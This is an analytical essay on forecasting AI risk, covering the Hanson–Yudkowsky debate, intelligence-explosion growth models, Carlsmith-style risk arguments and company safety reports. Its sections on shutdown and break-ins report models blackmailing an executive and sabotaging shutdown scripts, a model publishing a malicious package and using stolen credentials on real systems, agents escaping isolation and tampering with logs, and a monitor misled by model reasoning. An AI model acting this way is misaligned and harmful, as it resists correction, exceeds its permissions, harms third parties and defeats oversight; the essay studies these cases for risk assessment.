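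Philosophers have long argued about predictivism, the view that a theory deserves more credit for a fact it predicted than for one people already knew when they constructed it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018). The formula contains no dates, so a perfect reasoner could use old facts just as well as new ones, as Yudkowsky argued. Ngo argued that people are not perfect reasoners and tend to flatter their own theories when they estimate the 0.8 after learning the facts.

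The results also have to be reasonably independent. Ten passes by slightly different versions of one model may provide little more evidence than a single pass, which would leave the odds at about 0.89 to 1. If, under the risk theory, a dangerous AI would recognize the test and pass it on purpose, the probability of a pass under that theory should be at least the 0.9 it has under the rival theory. Then even a thousand passes would not count against the risk theory, and its defenders would have to find some other observation that they and the optimists predict differently.

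## Now that capable systems exist, which way of reasoning predicted them better?

Hanson and Yudkowsky left the best record to check. They argued at length in 2008, before anyone had built a capable system. Hanson reasoned from tested economic concepts, and Yudkowsky from his own ideas about how minds work. In 2023 a reader reread about 700 pages of their exchange, including a live debate from 2011 and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on growth curves, and posted a scorecard online.

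### Scoring the 2008 debate

The scorer picked out predictions that Hanson or Yudkowsky had generally made more than once and that events had since tested. For each one, the scorer asked whose followers would have been more surprised by the next 15 years. Five of the predictions seemed fairly clear:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
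| Which comes first, AI or computer emulations of scanned human brains? | Emulations, narrowly | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, once designs standardize | No | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one AI system help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on hardware or on better algorithms? | Hardware and accumulated knowledge | Algorithms | Hanson |

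Yudkowsky was most wrong about hardware. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human. But the computing power developers used for training doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and nearly every advance depended on it.

The scorer concluded that Hanson probably did slightly better, but that a different weighting of the topics could make it a tie or a clear win for Hanson. The scorer also thought Hanson's rule of trusting only tested abstractions worked well, because ordinary economics led him to expect that AI designs would converge and improvements would spread.

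Two other topics were too ambiguous to score. Hanson thought AI would need most of the knowledge people have accumulated, and Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without much of it. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as support. But language models learn from a large share of what people have written. The other topic was simple designs that work across many fields. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he had argued for something like this in the debate, and that GPT-3 turned out even simpler and more general than that. The scorer searched the text but couldn't find a clear version of his argument.

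Commenters disagreed with several of the scorer's calls. One would have given Yudkowsky the point about sharing, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch. On hardware, another compared sending today's chips back to 2008 with sending back only the papers that describe today's designs, and thought people with the papers would have got a long way on the hardware they had. A third thought the scorer had been too kind to Hanson, who admired Cyc because he expected each skill to need its own engineering. If that reading is fair, a single network that writes both essays and computer programs should have surprised him greatly.

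Another commenter distinguished forecasting from the astrologer's skill of writing things that later readers will take for correct predictions. If a prediction's date has passed and people still argue about whether it came true, it may have been astrology rather than a forecast.

A score of three to two is weak evidence about either man's method. With five questions, one of them had to win at least three, and the two questions about sharing are nearly the same. The score is also not a comparison of formal and informal reasoning, because neither man got any of the five answers from an equation. Hanson's one quantitative forecast, that the economy would double every week to every month, has not yet been tested.

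### What Yudkowsky thinks he got wrong

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the same history in 2021. Yudkowsky holds that projects usually fail before they reach the interesting difficulty their planners worried about, a rule he calls the Law of Earlier Failure. For example, a company that worries about serving a million users may never hire enough programmers to build its app.

Yudkowsky thought he had made a closely related mistake in 2008. Hanson doubted that AI would improve quickly, and Yudkowsky replied with the strongest argument he could find, which was self-improvement. He didn't consider that Hanson's doubts might fail earlier, for the more mundane reason that developers could make progress by using 10,000 specialized chips on a problem. He also said that because so many readers agreed with Hanson, he had thought mainly about how Hanson might be right and how to persuade those readers,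 and too little about how his own view might be wrong in either direction.

The scorer counts the success of scaling against Yudkowsky because hardware mattered more than he had expected, while Yudkowsky counts it against Hanson because AI became capable quickly and across many fields. They can both be right, since the scorer is talking about the cause of progress and Yudkowsky about its speed. If either man had written an equation in 2008 with separate terms for hardware and algorithms, readers could have asked him what exponent he put on hardware.

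In the same conversation, Ngo argued that anyone who had learned in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming should have become less confident that self-improvement was the thing to think about, even without knowing what the revolution would be. That seems right as a rule for forecasters, and it counts against high confidence in any single mechanism today. Yudkowsky stood by self-improvement, replying that he had always meant it as the way AI would go far beyond human ability, not the way it would reach human ability. If so, nothing since 2008 has tested the claim.

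### Growth models with numbers in them

Formal forecasts of AI have a mixed record too. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists several that compared computers with the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted it for the late 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a brain, and got a median date of 2050. Kurzweil and Legg look closest now, but nobody in 2000 could have told from the arithmetic that their assumptions were better than Moravec's.

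More recent models take up the question Yudkowsky posed in 2013, whether the returns on research are high enough for AI to keep speeding up its own development. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $E$ the amount of research effort. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = E^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, better software amounts to a proportionally larger research staff, so $E$ grows in step with $A$ and

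$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

The 2008 dispute depended on the unknown exponent in this growth equation. The exponent is above 1 whenever $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, so researchers try to estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which they call the returns to research effort.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the ratio from historical data on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9, would mean an explosion. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the 90 percent intervals for these estimates are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress would fade.

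Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the ninth takes about 16 days, and within a year and a half progress is ten times as fast as now. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 instead, the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is 0.89, which is well inside two of the intervals. Each doubling then takes 8 percent longer than the one before, and the ninth takes more than eight months.

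The data behind these estimates are thin. Ho and Whitfill measure research labor by counting the people who have published in a field. Computing power also grew rapidly during the years they studied, so some of the progress they attribute to research may be due to hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) adds that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, or from a handful of changes that help mainly at large scale. The estimates also err in the other direction. Most ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, and Chan and colleagues point out that many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

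The form of the equation matters as much as the numbers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A,$$

which grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. He also shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time it takes to build each new system shrinks toward zero, and the largest training runs can now take three months or more. Ord points out, too, that when $A$ stands for efficiency, the model describes a growing number of AI workers instead of smarter ones. Yudkowsky had complained of the same omission in Hanson's model in 2008.

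Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden nevertheless turned estimates of this kind into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They guess that such an explosion has about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten years' worth. They write that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", but they take the general size of the speedup seriously.

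### What the companies have measured

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connect the theory to something companies can observe. They ask how much research productivity rises with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI. Call that gain $g$. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the returns to research equal to 1, and they take from past data that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of software efficiency. AI progress can then keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power if

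$$1 \times g \times 6.5 > 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g > 0.15.$$

One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help, so the productivity gain is about 9 percent per point ($\ln 4 / 16 \approx 0.09$). At that rate, AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though they think the rate is rising.

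Modest changes to the inputs change that answer. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which Anthropic has already passed. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount for three months to keep its coding agents. If six people with agents do the work of ten without them, each is about 1.7 times as productive. Using that figure instead of the fourfold gain gives roughly 3 percent a point.

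The companies' other measurements show agents doing much more of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's figure for the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August.

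Progress has sped up far less than agent use. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports from the same OpenAI study that agent activity per researcher rose from half a workday to 5.7 workdays each day. By OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Growth in computing power may account for some of that 17 percent increase. OpenAI had warned in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of agent use, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

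So data have made the growth models much more informative, but not yet enough to show which side of the threshold we are on. Economists had this equation in the 1990s, and in 2008 nobody could have defended a number for its exponent. But even before there were data, the model was useful for deciding what to measure. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents, and nobody would know to ask for that from reading Good's paragraph. Modelers also change their minds about which data matter. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project used to extrapolate the length of the tasks AI can finish. They now prefer to use how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation of coding.

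### Blackmail and shutdown scripts

Unlike any of these models, the classical arguments predict, at least roughly, how an AI system will behave toward people, since instrumental convergence would lead a capable agent to resist being switched off.

In June 2025 Anthropic published a test of this on 16 models from several companies. Each model managed email for a fictional firm and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. This looks like instrumental convergence, but the researchers had deliberately closed off most gentler options, and the plot resembles a thriller, so a model trained on human writing might have been continuing the story. In a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation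 was real, it blackmailed him in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in under 7 percent of those where it said it was a test.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran a simpler experiment the same year. A model worked through a series of math problems and then received a warning that asking for the next one would trigger a script that shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setup and concluded from its written reasoning that it was trying to finish the problems. When they stated that obeying the shutdown took priority over the task, both Gemini and o3 stopped resisting.

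The DeepMind researchers saw this as a misunderstanding of the instructions rather than a drive to survive. But the coffee-fetching machine of the classical arguments has no drive to survive either. Like that machine, o3 couldn't finish its task once it was off. A single sentence was enough to fix the problem, though, which fits the classical picture less well. An agent with a fixed goal, like those in the power-seeking theorems, would not give way so easily.

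### Models that broke into real systems

Both of those experiments took place in invented settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models attacked real computers. Each model was doing a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

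Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed an account on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, which required an email address. To register an email address, it needed a phone number, so it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It then published a malicious package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database.

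Throughout the episode, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation but later withdrew it. Its researchers showed separate copies of the model the same computer output without the rest of the story, and the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. They also reran the episode from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real. In these reruns, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

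The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a full replica, and stopped as soon as it realized its mistake.

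Anthropic blamed what it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. When it rebuilt a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was worse in some respects. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on hacking tests in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents also got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

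### Confirmation, or a more human kind of failure?

People who accept the classical arguments can cite the phone number as evidence. Nobody asked Mythos 5 to acquire money, accounts or other people's credentials. It tried to get them because they would help with an unrelated task, as Omohundro predicted in 2008. The model had no secret goal of its own, but this argument doesn't require one, since the paperclip maximizer has none either. The agents that tampered with their records went further by avoiding oversight, which is also useful for many goals.

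The other reading is that these are familiar human faults. People who badly want to finish something often convince themselves that it does no harm. Before the incidents, Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating on tasks, and that developers would keep correcting them from one version to the next. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models, and the drop from 80 percent to 30 percent is the sort of improvement Barnett and colleagues expected.

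Two other details fit their account poorly. They thought people would notice problems in time to correct them, but Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of behavior this serious, and the company did not find a January incident until August. They had also argued that developers largely get the behavior they train for. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no definitive cause, although more alignment training did reduce it. Yudkowsky and Soares had said that nobody could reliably predict which motives training would produce, and the inconclusive search fits that claim better. They also said the motives would be alien, but a model that makes excuses is little evidence of that.

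Neither side had said beforehand how often something like this would happen, so the incidents are only weak evidence for one side over the other. They do count against the view that AI systems would remain passive tools. On that question, the prose arguments of 2008 did better than any equation because they described the kind of behavior to look for, but they didn't indicate how often it would occur or how much the rate would vary between models of similar ability.

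Much stronger systems could differ from these in either direction. They may have more to gain from escaping and be better at recognizing tests. In Anthropic's rebuilt exercise, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the exercise doesn't show what they would do in a real one. Reading a model's reasoning may not help much. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

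But greater ability doesn't determine how a model will behave, even among existing models. The internal research model that called off its attack was about as capable as Mythos 5. When Anthropic reran that episode, though, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

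## What standard short of proof is reasonable, and who has to meet it?

People have to decide what to do about advanced AI without a proof or a tested model of the danger. Several writers who take the danger seriously have instead offered structured arguments that give each premise a probability. Readers who disagree with a probability can replace it and see how the conclusion changes.

### Six premises and a number

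*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out the best-known argument of this kind. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | All premises so far |
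|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
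| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised his estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10. He had already warned that the numbers were unstable. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and it ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent when he tried low and high values for the premises. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the original 5 percent to 12, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8.

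His reasons are more useful than the numbers themselves. He gives the third premise only 40 percent because he expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone uses them. He gives the premise about a trillion dollars in damage (about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina) only 65 percent, largely because he expects smaller accidents to come first and people to respond to them. Someone who thinks the first two premises have already come true can set them to 100 percent, which raises the product to about 10 percent.

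The 2026 break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models look like the early accidents Carlsmith expected. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies reported slowing part of their training afterward to improve safety. Carlsmith hoped for this sort of correction, though he thought it could fail if capabilities rose too quickly or careful companies fell behind careless ones. Numbered premises also help people organize evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his argument as claims that can be assessed separately, including the claim that AI systems will know when they are in training.

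### A more confident argument, and a model for Cowen

Rob Bensinger wrote his version in answer to Chalmers's request, and its conclusion is much more confident. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* concerns AI that can reason about the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. Its five premises are approximately these:

1. Such systems will want to kill everyone if they can, unless they value human survival for its own sake.
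2. They won't value it.
3. Early ones will be capable enough to kill everyone.
4. If all this is true, and no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination is likely to come first, they will very likely do it.
5. No such breakthrough is likely to come first.

Bensinger qualifies the first three premises with "as a strong default". If that and "very likely" both mean 90 percent, and the premises are independent, the probability that all five hold is only 59 percent. Raising it to 90 percent would require each premise to be about 98 percent likely. The premises are probably not independent, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it shows how much confidence the argument needs. A lot also depends on the fifth premise, a forecast about researchers and governments that no theorem about rational agents could establish.

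Another group mapped the main disagreements about catastrophic risk, and how they depend on one another, in the *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the group then turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model. Readers can enter their own probabilities and compare them with those of experts who had reviewed Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median was 9.15 percent. In a distribution fitted to their answers, about a tenth of experts would put the risk above 17 percent and a twentieth above 27 percent. A few reviewers have no figure because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the question. Readers can also decide how much weight to give to broad analogies, such as what happens to a species when a smarter one appears.

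When people offered this to Cowen as the model he had asked for, one defense was that his own example of COVID works in a similar way. Epidemiologists have equations for how infections spread but rely on judgment for how the public will react. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the AI model also relies on judgment for the part that corresponds to the infection. It is closer to a well-organized survey, because nothing in it explains how the incentives of companies, regulators and AI systems would lead to a disaster, which an economist would want to see.

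A survey like that can still help people settle arguments. The model's creators cite a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where a shared model helped 20 of 22 organizations agree on a plan after decades of stalemate. That case differs from disputes about unbuilt AI systems because the organizations could inspect the platforms.

### Objecting to one premise at a time

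In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists what she sees as gaps in the case that AI will cause human extinction. She reduces the case to three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and the systems will be able to take control. For each objection, she describes what the world might look like if the objection were right, so readers can check it.

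Her first objection is that pursuing a goal comes in degrees. A thermostat does it weakly, while a machine that did it strongly might build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Customers may want something in between, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company by unforeseen means. AI systems would then try to make Walmart profitable without doing anything shocking. She also imagined that buyers might mostly want systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which transform an input without pursuing a goal. That now looks less plausible, because developers compete to sell agents.

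Grace's best-known objection concerns value fragility. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving boredom out of a list of human values might lead to a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Omitting something so basic is a mistake people make when they write a list from memory, and she thought a system that learned values from examples would make much smaller mistakes.

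This is a strong objection to the argument as Yudkowsky first made it. But an image generator produces typical faces, whereas he was worried about a system that searches for whatever scores highest. In 2014 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that would get high scores from a network trained to recognize objects. Some of the results looked like static to people, but the network classified them as familiar objects with more than 99 percent confidence. A system can learn a concept well enough for ordinary use and still get it badly wrong at the extremes, so Grace's objection is more convincing for systems that don't search for the highest score.

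On whether an AI could take control, she notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She argues that we should not expect a machine somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a whole society, though she accepts that a large number of such machines working together might.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will surpass people and escape their control requires general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding the means to a given goal. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the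 conclusion doesn't follow.

One reply is that a machine might be able to think about whether its goal is worthwhile without caring about the answer. Carlsmith gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. Making it smarter would make it better at losing, but wouldn't lead it to see that it ought to win. He also avoids the ambiguity in his own argument by specifying what the AI systems can do and hardly using the word "intelligence". So Müller and Cannon found a real fault in one wording, which a later version can fix. They claimed no more than that, and told a critic online that they had tried to strengthen the standard argument and failed, but that another argument might succeed.

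### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky objects to multiplying a long series of probabilities, which he calls the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. His example is from August 2015, when Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, which made his overall chance $0.5^6$, or less than 2 percent. Trump won. A single result can't show that 2 percent was wrong, but a candidate who survives four stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50 percent.

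People tend not to make that adjustment. Suppose someone gives a 40 percent chance that alignment is hard and a 40 percent chance that misaligned systems will do enormous damage. If she learned that alignment was hard, she might raise the second figure to 70 percent. The chance of both is then 28 percent, but if she forgets to raise the second figure, she gets 16 percent. People are also reluctant to go above 90 percent for any premise, and ten premises at 90 percent each multiply to 35 percent. An AI might also take over quietly, by legal means, without doing a trillion dollars of damage.

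Carlsmith anticipated these problems. He treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for other routes to the same catastrophe. He also restated the argument with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. That is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and deliberately kept his numbers consistent. His better reply is that some outcomes require a long series of events, and someone who uses fewer premises or estimates the final probability in one step may not notice how many things have to happen.

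Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to suspect that a product like 5 percent is too low, but it doesn't support 95 percent or any other particular number. To justify a higher one, someone has to go back to the premises and say which probabilities should be higher.

### Uncertainty is not evidence of safety

Cowen wanted to see a model before he would share the alarm about AI. In March 2023 he argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He thought long arguments for doom give people an "illusion of predictability". In his view, destruction is easier to describe than how a transformed society would hold together, so people become more pessimistic the longer they think about it. He concluded that society should go ahead with AI.

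The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that "we have no idea what will happen" does not imply "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, people would not know what to expect, and they would not find that reassuring. He also recalled that early in the COVID pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus turned out to spread that way.

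Cowen could say that most major inventions have turned out well. Alexander answers that a dozen or so times in human evolution, a smarter species has appeared and the older one has died out. Neither record fits AI very well, because earlier inventions couldn't make their own plans and apes didn't design their successors or decide when to release them. Someone has to argue for one comparison over the other, and Alexander complains that Cowen did not do so.

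Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent, but his reply to Cowen doesn't support that figure. He also suggests giving a 50 percent chance to any statement we know nothing about. The answer then depends on how we divide up the possibilities, a fault he had just pointed out in another argument. If we know nothing about whether AI will kill people, enslave them or leave them alone, each outcome gets 50 percent and the total is 150 percent.

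In July 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that all estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an engineer can sometimes calculate a failure rate from tested theory. People forecasting extinction from AI can do neither, and nobody can check whether their forecasts are any good. In a 2022 tournament, experts on AI gave a median of 3 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, while people with excellent records on ordinary forecasts gave 0.38 percent. The two groups discussed their reasons at length and still disagreed.

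It would be hard to tell which forecaster was right even if the event could be repeated. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of a hundred independent disasters, another gives 0.1 percent, and none of them happens. The probability of this outcome is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ under the first forecast and $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$ under the second, so a hundred results would favor the second by only about 2.5 to 1.

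Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having whether the risk is large or negligible. That is good advice where such policies exist, but their objection to estimating the risk applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. A government that allows development to continue because the risk is probably small is also relying on an estimate, even if nobody has written it down.

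### A company's argument for safety

AI companies have begun to publish their own structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

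The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims, two of them with subclaims. It argues, for example, that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

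METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If they are right, the conclusion that the risk is low becomes less secure as the models become more capable.

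Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had much more private data. They again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

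The multiple-stage objection also applies to Anthropic's argument that undetected, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four reasons, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. If two of the reasons each made misalignment five times less likely and the other two each halved its likelihood, together they would reduce the risk a hundredfold, provided they were independent. But if all four would fail together, because the models had learned to behave well whenever anyone was checking, they might barely reduce it. Critics who fault Carlsmith for multiplying probabilities that are not independent should check safety arguments for the same mistake.

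Cotra criticizes AI companies much as Barnett and his colleagues criticized Yudkowsky and Soares. She writes that the companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to "verify" or "disprove". For example, the companies report good scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or just better at the tests. She doesn't think auditors can fix this by checking the existing claims. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence, so that scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work.

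### A standard for both sides

The companies couldn't meet the demand that Cowen made of the worriers either, since nobody has a tested model showing that a highly capable AI will be safe. Neither side could meet a requirement to confidently rule out the alternative, but both can meet Chalmers's request. Each side could also reasonably be asked how confident it is in each premise and what evidence would change its mind. A critic who dismisses a risk estimate of 5 percent as made up should be equally skeptical of a company's claim that the risk is "low", unless the company can show better evidence for it.

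The companies have less excuse for falling short, because they hold most of the evidence and decide when to release a model that could harm people who never agreed to the risk. After seeing examples that the public version of Anthropic's report leaves out, METR came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which people without access to those examples could not have worked out.

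A standard also has little force if nothing happens when someone fails to meet it. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to slowing or stopping if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the third version, published in 2026, had dropped this commitment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints the exchange. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the new policy calls for a "strong argument" that risk is low but binds Anthropic to very little, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

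How strong the evidence should be depends on what someone wants to do with it. Let $p$ be the chance of catastrophe, $L$ the loss if it happens, $r$ the share of the risk that a precaution would remove, and $c$ its cost. On average, the precaution is worth taking if

$$p\,r\,L > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{rL}.$$

Suppose the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and count each life as \$1 million, which is low by the standards of US regulators. Then $L$ is \$8 quadrillion. A delay that cost \$50 billion and removed a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile if $p$ were above 1 in 16,000, which is far below even the 0.38 percent from the forecasting tournament. People who disagree about $p$ could therefore still agree on the delay. A long worldwide halt that cost \$400 trillion in lost growth and medical progress, and removed only a fifth of the risk because some countries cheated,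 would require $p$ to be above 25 percent. Alexander's estimate of 33 percent would justify the halt, but an estimate of 10 percent would not.

These costs are invented, but they show why someone who calls for a halt needs a much better argument than someone who asks a company to publish its test results. Companies would have to remove trade secrets before publishing, but the burden is otherwise small.

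Some people would also count all the future generations who would never be born. That makes $L$ so large that almost any $p$ would justify a halt, even an invented one. The decision then depends mostly on $r$, which is also hard to estimate and can be negative. Amodei says that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better protection against hacking, and that it probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting. He also argues that Anthropic has more influence over the safety of other companies while it is at the frontier. If he is right, a precaution that made Anthropic lose its lead could leave people less safe. That claim about how other companies would behave needs evidence as much as any premise in Carlsmith's argument does.
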